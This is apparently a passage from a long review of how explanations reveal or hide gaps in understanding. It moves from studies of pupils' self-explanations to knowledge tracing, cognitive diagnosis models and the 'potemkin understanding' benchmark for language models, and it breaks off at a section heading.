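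A person's explanation can quickly go out of date. Before reading the text, one pupil in the circulation study said that blood goes from the heart to the lungs and then around the body. When he read that oxygenated blood returns to the left atrium, which is part of the heart, he corrected himself, explaining that the blood "has to go back to the heart" before going anywhere else. About a quarter of all the pupils' self-explanations were wrong, but this did not seem to harm their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that putting a wrong idea into words may make it easier to notice when a later sentence contradicts it. A teacher who wrote down one of these wrong explanations might have recorded a misconception that lasted only a few minutes.

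In *Self-Explaining Photosynthesis to Achieve Conceptual Change*, 118 undergraduates answered multiple-choice questions about processes that students often misunderstand, then explained the correct answers. Those who explained accurately tended to do better on a test a week later, and those who explained inaccurately tended to do worse. This gives some support for treating a wrong explanation as a sign of a gap and a correct one as a sign that there isn't one. But the lowest-scoring group mostly avoided explaining, so their explanations gave little evidence of what they misunderstood.

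The same person can also hold both a correct explanation and a wrong one. Chi and colleagues describe a child from another researcher's work who had read about blood clots. When asked how a cut heals, the child said that platelets in the blood form a scab, which protects the skin. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Each answer made sense by itself, and he had not used one to correct the other. A teacher who asked only the first question would have concluded that he understood.

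### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
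3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Across several versions of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that other researchers have found the illusion of understanding in children and experts.

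One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday English encourages this confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. So people may rate themselves highly because they have answered an easier question than the one asked. Similarly, when someone asks for an explanation with a vague question, a fluent answer about use can pass for an answer about mechanism.

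*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Budge and colleagues) reports that people who tried to explain how a zip works also gave themselves lower ratings for how snow forms. Its three studies, published two decades after the original experiments, tested the usual account, which was that people lower their ratings because they run into specific gaps as they write. For example, someone explaining a zip gets as far as the slider and realises that they don't know how it joins the teeth. That account can't explain the lower ratings for snow, because thinking about zips wouldn't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow.

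Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general. If so, a lower rating is poor evidence of how well they understand any particular topic, since someone who understood snow well might lower their rating too. The written explanation is more useful for finding gaps than the change in the rating, because a reader who knows how zips work can see which step is missing.

### Reports of reasons

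People can be wrong about their own behaviour, just as they can be wrong about how a zip works, but they may have no way of discovering their errors about themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

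In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then named a brand of detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to say Tide. When asked why, they seldom mentioned the words and tended to say that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what causes such behaviour. They noted that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave, so the participants did not seem to be using information that only they had.

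If that were true of all verbal reports, asking a pupil how they got 2/5 would be pointless. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that a report's accuracy depends on what one asks and when. In their account, people can report information they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. The most reliable method is to have them think aloud as they work. Reports made immediately afterwards can also be accurate, but as time passes people forget information and begin to infer the rest. Questions about causes or general habits invite inference from the start, since the answer may be something the person never had in mind.

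By this standard, the shoppers could not have given a good answer, because the effect of position shows up only when someone compares the choices of many shoppers. But a child adding fractions may well be thinking "one plus one is two, two plus three is five" and could say so. When Erlwanger asked Benny how he had decided on an answer, he was asking for something closer to this kind of report than to an account of what had influenced him. However, a pupil who has used a wrong rule for years may apply it without thinking about it, and Ericsson and Simon's conditions give no assurance that such a pupil can report the rule.

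The conditions also separate thinking aloud from self-explanation. Chi and Bassok cite several studies in which people who thought aloud performed no differently from people who worked in silence, which suggests that talking did not alter their thinking. Giving reasons, however, seems to alter it. In a 1962 study by Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith, people moved disks between pegs in a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. Those who had to give a reason for each move later did better on a harder version. A teacher who wants to know how a pupil is solving a problem should therefore ask the pupil to say what they are thinking as they work, and ask why only afterwards.

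### Knowledge that people don't put into words

Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave reasons that were not the real ones. People can also leave out something they know, so their explanations understate their understanding. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern found children doing this in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries* (1998). They gave 31 German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 over several sessions. A child can solve this by adding 5 and then subtracting it, or can see at once that the answer is 18.

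The researchers timed each answer, then asked the child how they had solved the problem. Children of this age were slow to work out the sum, so an answer within about four seconds suggested that the child had used the shortcut. Nearly nine in ten children began to answer this quickly while still saying that they had done the addition and subtraction. They usually reported the shortcut only later. Some may have kept quiet about it because it felt like cheating, but even then a teacher relying on their explanations would have underestimated them.

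Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow (1986) found that children's gestures can be another sign of unspoken knowledge. They gave children aged five to eight problems such as judging whether the amount of water changes when an adult pours it from a tall, narrow glass into a short, wide dish. Young children often say that it does. When explaining why, a child who has noticed both height and width may say only that one container is taller, while using their hands to show that the other is wider.

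Some children's gestures and words differed in this way in at least half of their explanations. When the researchers taught the children about such problems, these children were more likely to improve than those whose gestures matched their words. This suggests that children who show the mismatch are ready to learn the concept. They did have a gap in understanding, since they thought the amount of water had changed, but their spoken explanations made the gap look larger than it was.

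### What carries over to a language model

A language model is easier to study than a pupil in one respect, because a researcher can test the same model both with and without explaining. Chi and colleagues had to compare pupils who explained with other pupils who did not. Explaining something does not change a model's parameters. The explanation becomes part of the text the model works from, so it can affect the rest of the conversation, but a researcher can start a new conversation, without any stored notes from the old one, and test the model as it was before.

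Researchers can repeat many of these experiments on a model. They can present identical options in different positions and ask the model for its reasons, or have it comment on a worked example line by line and count how often it reports a difficulty. A model could miss gaps in its understanding, as the weaker physics students did, which is one reason to test how well models explain their own mistakes.

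They can also ask a model to rate its understanding before and after an explanation, but if the second rating is lower, the model might only be judging the explanation as a piece of text, as any reader could. To check this, they could replace its explanation with another model's and see whether the rating falls by as much. They could also use the design of Meyers and colleagues and have the model explain something unrelated.

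Ericsson and Simon's conditions are harder to apply to a model. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud in that the model writes it before the answer, but thinking aloud is supposed to leave a person's performance unchanged, while writing out the steps can improve a model's. In this respect, a chain of thought is more like a pupil's written working than a commentary on work done elsewhere. The conditions also depend on distinguishing information a person is attending to from information they are not, and it is unclear how to make that distinction among a model's activations.

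Solution times have no close counterpart in most language models, which do roughly the same amount of computation for each token. A model that answers 18 + 5 − 5 in one token therefore takes about as long whether or not it uses the shortcut of cancelling the 5s. The length of its chain of thought is a rough substitute, but its pattern of errors might be a better one. A model that adds and then subtracts a number should make more mistakes as that number gets longer, while a model that uses the shortcut should not.

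For a model that produces only text, the nearest equivalents to gestures are its activations and the probabilities it gives to words it does not choose. Both could contain knowledge that is missing from the model's explanation. But a teacher can see a child's hands during an ordinary conversation, while a researcher needs access to the model's internal numbers and has to decide in advance what to look for.

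## Knowledge tracing and cognitive diagnosis

A teacher who has a pupil's answers and explanations must decide how much weight to give each, because slips and guesses can make either misleading. Since the early 1990s, tutoring programs have dealt with this problem through knowledge tracing, which updates an estimate of a learner's mastery of a skill after each response. The same calculation works for explanations if someone can estimate how often they are misleading.

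### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe a program that teaches students to write short pieces of code. It contains several hundred rules for doing so, and for each rule it keeps an estimate of the probability that the student has learned it. The calculation uses four numbers, here with invented values:

| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
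|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery | Probability that the student has the skill before the first problem | 0.5 |
| Learning (t) | Probability that a student without the skill acquires it at each opportunity to use it | 0.1 |
| Guess (g) | Probability that a student without the skill answers correctly | 0.2 |
| Slip (s) | Probability that a student with the skill answers wrongly | 0.1 |

If p is the current estimate of mastery, Bayes' theorem gives the new estimate:

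after a right answer: p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g)

after a wrong answer: ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − g))

In a hypothetical group of 100 students, 50 have the skill. Among the students who have it, 45 answer correctly and 5 slip. Among those who don't, 10 guess correctly and 40 get it wrong. So 45 of the 55 right answers come from students with the skill, and one right answer raises the estimated probability that a student has it from 0.5 to 0.82. Only 5 of the 45 wrong answers come from students with the skill, so one wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.11.

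The program then raises the updated estimate, p′, to p′ + (1 − p′)t, to allow for the chance that the student has just learned the rule. This turns 0.82 into 0.84 and 0.11 into 0.20. The program uses the same formula after right and wrong answers, and it assumes that students never forget. The tutor counts a rule as mastered once the estimate reaches 0.95, which in this example takes two right answers in a row.

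Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, report how well these estimates predicted test scores. In one study, 25 students practised until their estimate for every rule reached 0.95. The method predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, but the students averaged 88%, 81% and 81%. Follow-up studies found no sign that the students had tried less hard on the tests or forgotten what they had learned. The researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, the screen showed a tick beside each skill a student had mastered, so a student could choose an operation because it had no tick.

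The method's overestimates were largest for students with weak factual knowledge of the programming language. Adding a factual knowledge score to the calculation raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores on the last test from 0.57 to 0.81, although this study had only 16 students. Measuring factual knowledge can therefore improve a prediction of what people will be able to do, even when a long record of their answers is already available. This is a reason to hope that explanations would improve predictions too.

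### An explanation as one more observation

To include an explanation in the calculation, one treats it as another response with its own guess and slip rates. A slip is now a wrong explanation from a system that has the concept, and a guess is a correct explanation from a system that lacks it or cannot use it. Language models have seen many correct definitions in training, so suppose that the guess rate for a definition is 0.9 and the slip rate is 0.05. Starting from 0.5 and leaving out the learning step, the estimates become:

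| Response | Guess | Slip | Mastery if right | Mastery if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a problem | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Definition of the concept | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

With these rates, a correct definition gives almost no evidence of understanding, while a wrong one is moderately good evidence of a gap. Twenty-eight independent correct definitions would raise the estimate only as much as one right answer does. In practice they would not be independent, since a model that has memorised a definition can keep repeating it.

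Odds make the reason for the difference easier to see. A correct explanation multiplies the odds of mastery by (1 − s)/g, and a wrong one multiplies them by s/(1 − g). When the guess rate g is 0.9, the first factor is at most 1.11, so a correct explanation can raise an estimate of 0.5 to only 0.53, even if the system never slips.

A wrong explanation is not always strong evidence either. A wrong definition would lower the estimate to 0.09 if the slip rate fell to 0.01, but would leave it unchanged if the slip rate rose to 0.1, because systems with the concept would then get the definition wrong as often as systems without it. So we can infer a gap from a wrong explanation only if slips are much rarer than failures by systems that have the gap.

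The guess rate is 1 minus the sensitivity of a diagnostic test, and the slip rate is 1 minus the specificity, both described earlier. The invented test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% therefore has a guess rate of 0.4 and a slip rate of 0.1. A correct explanation on that test would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.69, which is far more useful than a rise to 0.51. The size of the increase depends heavily on the guess rate.

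One way to estimate the guess and slip rates of explanations is to have a model explain many concepts and then give it varied problems on each. The guess rate is the share of correct explanations among the concepts it cannot use, and the slip rate is the share of wrong explanations among those it can. Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models fail to use concepts they have defined correctly. That rate is a share of the correctly defined concepts, not of the concepts the model cannot use, so it has to be converted to give a guess rate.

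The other way is to infer the rates from the responses. Corbett and colleagues choose the four values for each rule that best fit the sequences of right and wrong responses from a representative group of students, so nobody needs to know beforehand which students have the skill. This doesn't work with a single explanation of each concept. Suppose a model explains 80% of concepts correctly. It might understand 80% and explain those perfectly, or it might understand half, explain those perfectly and recite correct explanations of 60% of the rest. Statisticians call such rates unidentifiable because different values would produce the same data. Adding problems that require the model to use each concept can distinguish these possibilities.

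The form of a question can also affect its guess and slip rates. Many texts define a haiku, but fewer explain why a particular poem is not one, so a question about the poem should have a lower guess rate. It may also have a higher slip rate, because the model could also miscount the syllables.

### Cognitive diagnosis models

Knowledge tracing is simplest when each response depends on one skill. When a question requires several skills, a wrong answer doesn't show which ones the person lacks. A cognitive diagnosis model deals with this by comparing the person's whole pattern of right and wrong answers with a table of the skills each question requires, called a Q-matrix. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) credits Kikumi Tatsuoka with proposing the Q-matrix in 1983.

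de la Torre (2009), in *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation*, uses such a table for subtracting fractions and mixed numbers. Here are five of its 15 questions, where 1 means that the question requires the skill:

| Question | Subtract fractions | Simplify | Separate whole number from fraction | Borrow from whole number | Convert whole number to fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/7 − 4/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
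| 3 7/8 − 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 4/5 − 3 2/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 3/5 − 4/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 − 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", assumes that a pupil needs every skill marked for a question. Let α_k be 1 if the pupil has skill k and 0 otherwise, and let q_k be the table's entry for that skill. Then

η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × α_K^q_K

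is 1 if the pupil has all the required skills and 0 if any are missing. The probability of a right answer is (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η), which is simply 1 − s for pupils with all the skills and g for everyone else. Each question has its own slip and guess rates.

Suppose a pupil gets the first three questions right and the last two wrong. Both wrong answers are to questions that need borrowing, so the most likely diagnosis is that the pupil cannot borrow. A pupil with all five skills would have had to slip on both questions. But these answers show very little about whether the pupil can convert a whole number to a fraction, because the only question that needs this skill also needs borrowing. A test designer could fix this by adding a question that needs conversion but not borrowing.

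Five skills give 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. The software estimates how common each profile is and the slip and guess rates, then finds which profiles best fit each pupil. In data from 2,144 pupils, de la Torre estimated that those with the three skills needed for 7 3/5 − 4/5 would answer it correctly 87% of the time, which means a slip rate of 13%.

"Guess" here also includes any correct method that the table leaves out. A pupil who cannot borrow could rewrite 7 3/5 as 38/5, subtract 4/5 and get 34/5, which is 6 4/5. DINA would count this as a guess even if the pupil could do it every time.

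The table can also leave out a skill that pupils need. It lists the same single skill for 3/4 − 3/8 as for 6/7 − 4/7, although only the first requires finding a common denominator. If a pupil can subtract only when the denominators are equal, the model can only count the resulting error as a slip or rate the pupil as unable to subtract fractions at all. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) therefore includes a step that uses students' answers to look for mistakes in the table. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) also gives a statistic that flags questions weak students often get right. A similar check might well flag questions that ask a language model for a definition.

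### Diagnoses made from text

Both methods described so far record only that a skill is missing, whether a pupil has no idea how to borrow in subtraction or always takes the smaller digit from the larger. The pupils' own words could show the difference, so researchers have tried to trace knowledge from text as well as from right and wrong answers.

In a tutoring conversation, a program first has to decide which skill each of the student's statements involves and whether the statement is correct. It can then update its estimates as before, but any marking errors add to the slip and guess rates, and enough of them can make the method useless. When the small language models that Lee and colleagues tested were given more of the conversation, they accepted right and wrong answers about equally often. An estimate of mastery should hardly change when such a model accepts an answer.

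Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, replace the list of probabilities with a written summary of what a student knows. Their method has two stages:

1. One language model, the encoder, reads a student's past questions and answers and writes the summary.
2. A second language model, the decoder, sees only this summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly.

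The summary scores well if the predictions are accurate, so a fluent but empty description of the student would score badly. Writing the summary appears to be the hard part, because GPT-4o predicted 98% of artificial students' answers when it was given a perfect description of each student.

One of these students could add, subtract and multiply but not divide. The student also failed at calculations involving 6 or negative numbers, and forgot to carry in addition. A conventional diagnosis model gave only scores of 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. The written summary mentioned the trouble with negative numbers and with multiplying by 6. But it also suggested a difficulty with 7, listed subtraction as a weakness, and described the student's addition as excellent, leaving out the failure to carry. The summary is more informative than the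 four scores, but a teacher who acted on it would still make mistakes.

Berthon and van der Schaar also trained an encoder by rewarding it for summaries that led to accurate predictions. The predictions improved, and the summaries more accurately described which skills the students had mastered, but the encoder did not become significantly better at detecting misconceptions. Knowing that a student usually fails at subtraction may be enough to predict most answers, so the reward does little to train the encoder to identify why the student fails.

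The results for real students are less clear. On data from the maths platform Eedi, GPT-5 predicted 68% of answers correctly from its summaries, compared with 71% from the full record. The students got about 68% of the questions right, so always predicting a right answer would have done about as well. But a version with a specially trained decoder ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any of 14 established methods.

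### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have also used cognitive diagnosis on language models. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on 70 concepts from the Chinese accountancy exam, with three questions per concept, and had each model answer every question ten times. They looked for a small number of underlying skills that could explain both the models' answers and the experts' labels for the questions, then combined these skills into a score for each model on each concept. They did not use DINA's "and" rule.

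Models with the same overall accuracy had different profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ByteDance's Doubao model both answered 84% of the questions correctly, but Gemini did better on leases and contingencies, while Doubao did better on investment and financing decisions. The profile is therefore more useful than overall accuracy to someone choosing a model to work on leases.

The counts of mastered concepts were stranger. GLM4 had mastered the most, 40, with only 63% accuracy, while the Doubao version with 84% accuracy had mastered 34. If mastery meant getting at least nine in ten answers right, GLM4 got at most about a quarter of the questions right on the other 30 concepts. Such a sharp split is possible, but three questions per concept are few, and some of the difference may come from how the analysis estimates mastery.

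Kuang and colleagues checked one of the diagnoses, that Claude 3.5 lacked two particular concepts. The model had answered all six questions on them incorrectly, and four of five auditing experts assigned all six to the same concepts as the original labels. This confirms that the labels were sensible, but the diagnosis came from those same six answers, so new questions on the two concepts would have been a better test. The researchers also limited answers to 64 tokens, which left little room for working, so some errors may have been slips.

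In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used cognitive diagnosis to study unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They tried eight methods of removing knowledge of cyberattacks from two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To have enough students to test, they counted each original model and each version saved during unlearning as a student, and created artificial students by sampling from the answers.

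Their profiles showed that unlearning could be uneven. One method reduced Llama's accuracy on questions about cyberattacks from 62% to 50% but left its knowledge of reconnaissance, or gathering information about a target, largely intact. Average mastery across concepts added little to plain accuracy, since the averages from two of the diagnosis methods correlated with accuracy at 0.93 and 0.96. The profiles were useful because they showed which concepts remained. The researchers used this information to train some of the models again to unlearn a remaining concept, which reduced the models' mastery of it and slightly weakened their other abilities.

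Low scores in this study did not always mean that the knowledge was gone. Another method cut Llama's accuracy to 14%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, and its conversational quality score to the lowest possible value. A model that can no longer write coherently will fail questions about concepts it may still know, so its slip rate is much higher.

A simpler alternative is to calculate the percentage of right answers for each concept. When every question tests one concept, a cognitive diagnosis may add little to this. It is more useful when questions combine concepts, as in the harder part of Lang and colleagues' test, where questions required an average of 2.1 attack techniques each. Even then, the diagnosis depends on an accurate table of the skills each question requires.

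### Do the assumptions hold for a language model?

A model with fixed parameters does not learn between separate conversations, so the learning rate should be zero. This makes it easier to trace than a pupil, because old answers stay relevant and their order doesn't matter. But if the developer updates the model, the tracing has to start again.

A language model can still copy a method from earlier in a conversation, so each question should be asked in a new conversation. Corbett and colleagues found a similar effect in algebra students who had to do the same kind of calculation twice in each problem. The students made fewer errors the second time, apparently because they could repeat what they had just done. Treating all attempts alike gave a learning rate of 0.44, but separate estimates gave 0.22 for first attempts and 0.94 for second attempts.

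DINA assumes that, once we know a person's skills, each answer is independent of the others. A language model's repeated answers to the same question break this assumption. With the rates in the first example, ten right answers would multiply the odds of mastery by about 3.4 million, even if all ten were the same memorised answer. Averaging the answers into one score per question, as Kuang and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

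Repeated answers can also suggest that "has the skill" and "lacks the skill" are too few categories. In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to each factual question and sort the model's knowledge into mastered, confused and missing, based on how often the answers are right and how much probability the model gave to the words it produced. If the model is right half the time, its knowledge counts as confused, whereas knowledge tracing has to treat the same record as a mixture of slips and guesses.

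This sampling shows how answers vary when the question stays the same, but answers also vary with the wording. Simhi and colleagues found error rates of 4% to 24% when only the surrounding text changed, and these can serve as slip rates. With a guess rate of 0.2, a wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.05 if the slip rate is 4%, but only to 0.23 if it is 24%. A slip rate measured with one wording may therefore make a diagnosis look much more certain than it is.

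The list of skills is harder to check. In *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026) applied a table of skills developed with American students to 4,750 students in the United States and 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg. On 14 of the 30 questions, students with the same estimated skills had substantially different chances of a right answer in the two groups. Changing the table slightly made little difference. Naylor and colleagues conclude that the two groups reasoned differently about forces. If a list of skills does not transfer fully between two groups of physics students, there is little reason to assume that it will transfer to language models. The same comparison between students and models would show on which questions the two groups have different chances of a right answer despite having the same estimated skills.

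Errors in the list can also show up as unexpected jumps in difficulty. In one algebra lesson, students' error rate on a supposedly single skill, writing a quadratic formula, fell over three problems and then rose sharply on the fourth. Corbett and colleagues found that the first three formulas had no constant term, while the fourth did, so the students were learning two skills. A language model with fixed parameters has no learning curve, but a researcher can still compare its error rates on the two kinds of formula. If the model reliably succeeds on one kind and fails on the other, the table should list them separately, even if a teacher would call them the same skill.

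## Correct explanations of concepts a model cannot use

A correct definition is weak evidence that a language model understands a concept if the model can also define concepts it can't use. In a June 2025 paper, Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models define a concept correctly but fail to use it, and found such failures in every model they tested. They call these failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. The paper is the most direct test so far of whether a correct explanation rules out a gap in understanding, though some of its figures are easy to misread.

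### Keystones and potemkins

A keystone is a set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation of a concept would get entirely right. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku.

| | The definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
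| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| A language model | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The definition is a keystone by itself because both kinds of mistaken person reject it. The two poems form a keystone only together, because someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 is right about the 4-4-4 poem, and someone who accepts any three lines is right about the 5-7-5 poem.

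The model's row matches none of the human ones. The model accepts the correct definition, which in this example would prove that a person understood haikus, but then accepts a poem that breaks the definition. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f agrees with the correct interpretation f* on a whole keystone but f ≠ f*. Any string on which the two differ, such as the 4-4-4 poem here, is a potemkin.

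Every keystone works equally well for people, but the choice can matter for a model, since this one passes the definition test but fails the one with the pair of poems. The framework therefore shows only that a short test designed around human misunderstandings may not work for models, and leaves open whether some other short test would. To design a better one, a tester would need to know how models misunderstand a concept, much as the designers of BUGGY needed to know pupils' bugs.

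Mancoridis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to exams. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions from a school exam should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But people usually want to know whether the model can do other things with the concepts, and the score is evidence of this only if the model has no potemkins.

In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that they don't rhyme. GPT-4o could state the rule and judge the rhyme, but it did not use both when it filled in the blank. Perhaps it chose "soft" because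 the word sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", although one example can't show that.

### How often models fail to use what they define

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept. The researchers themselves marked the definitions and judged 94.2% correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task, and the researchers counted only the answers about concepts the model had defined correctly.

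| Task | Example | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with some of its words missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the share of answers that are wrong, but the researchers doubled it for classification so that a rate of 1 would mean a model did no better than chance. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. The reported classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The models did worse on the other two tasks, even though the reported rates for those tasks are lower. One version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates it lists for the seven models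 average 0.55.

The models defined almost every concept correctly, including many they then misused. A correct definition could therefore make a tester only slightly more confident that a model can use the concept, as with the guess rate of 0.9 in the knowledge-tracing example.

Some of the failures may have little to do with how well a model understands the concept. Every game that Gemini 2.0 wrote for the generation task was wrong, yet it misclassified only 18% of the game theory examples. The generation task was demanding. For Pareto optimality, a model had to fill a 3 × 3 table of payoffs so that it contained exactly the requested number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Sometimes it also had to avoid repeating any number. A person who understood the concept could easily make a mistake in such a table. The failure rates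 for generation are also based on few answers, because each model wrote only one example per concept.

The classification of psychological biases has a different weakness, which is that the correct answers are partly a matter of judgement. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority whether, for example, the writer was showing "naive cynicism". DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of these questions wrong but 9% of those on game theory, where the correct answers are more clear-cut. The model may understand game theory better, but some of its "errors" on the posts may have been reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

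A single definition may be too easy a keystone, as Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge. They simulated stricter ones, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found only modest improvements in how often it then "understood" the concept. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. If errors are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time passes this test 60% of the time, while one that is right 72.5% of the time passes it 4% of the time. A model can therefore improve a good deal and still usually fail.

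### Contradictory answers

A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because its answers contradict one another. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each item was an example.

The incoherence score is again double the share of disagreements. The average was 0.22, so the models disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 0.64, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, had the lowest, 0.03. The paper gives a range of 0.02 to 0.64 across models and domains, but its breakdown by domain shows scores from 0 to 1.04. Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, which means it was slightly worse than chance at recognising its own examples.

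Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 better than Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL made the most classification errors (33%) but disagreed with its own examples only 6.5% of the time. It may have had consistent misconceptions, or its own examples may have been easier to classify than the researchers'. Either way, a low incoherence score is poor evidence of understanding, because a model that always treated haikus as 5-8-5 poems would score 0.

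The researchers also devised a procedure that needs no human markers:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, and also writes a version of the answer that contains a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it marks both versions as correct or incorrect.

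A potemkin is any mark that differs from the expected one. The average reported rate was 0.62, which is also a doubled figure, so about 31% of the marks were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking was wrong, and both errors show a misunderstanding. The procedure also misses wrong answers that the model accepts.

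In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Marking it wrong was a mistake, but Claude may only have miscounted the generations.

The instructions required the model to accept an answer only if everything in it was correct, including the reasoning, so the model could also reject a right answer because of one careless step. And if the "subtle error" from the third step was not actually an error, a model that correctly accepted the answer would still count as having a potemkin. The rate therefore leaves out some misunderstandings and includes some false positives. It is a lower bound only if there are few false positives, which nobody has checked.

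The two automatic tests also give conflicting results for reasoning models. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that DeepSeek-R1 was more coherent than DeepSeek-V3 but had a higher potemkin rate, 0.50 compared with 0.38. The post doesn't explain why, but R1 may have written harder questions or marked more strictly, since each model wrote and marked its own test.

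### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their benchmark to people. They chose to show certain failures, such as the one about "soft", because they think no person who understood the concept would make them. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions to pass exams. Its author expects that people would make fewer errors than the models did, but wanted this measured. The post halves all three reported rates to undo the doubling, which understates the error rates for generation and editing because the researchers had not doubled those two.

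In the self-explanation study by Chi and colleagues, students' initial statements of Newton's laws did not predict which students would be able to use the laws. This is some evidence from humans against relying on definitions, although the statements were too incomplete to count as passing a full keystone.

A keystone is by definition a test that a person passes only if they understand the concept, so we need evidence that asking for a given definition is such a test. If many people can also recite definitions of concepts they can't use, then definitions are a poor test for everyone, and models are not unusual in failing this way. Comparing how often people and models misuse concepts they have defined correctly could settle this.

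Models and people do share some errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models made similar errors on problems about everyday causes when one word was changed so that the right answer changed. A second group of 70 people helped check that the human errors were more than inattention. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, the model gemma-4-12b's answers matched individual people's answers about as closely as people's answers matched one another's. This makes human tests somewhat more informative about models, but a keystone can fail because of a single misunderstanding that people never have, and a high average similarity can't rule that out.

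### Questions that a model writes for itself

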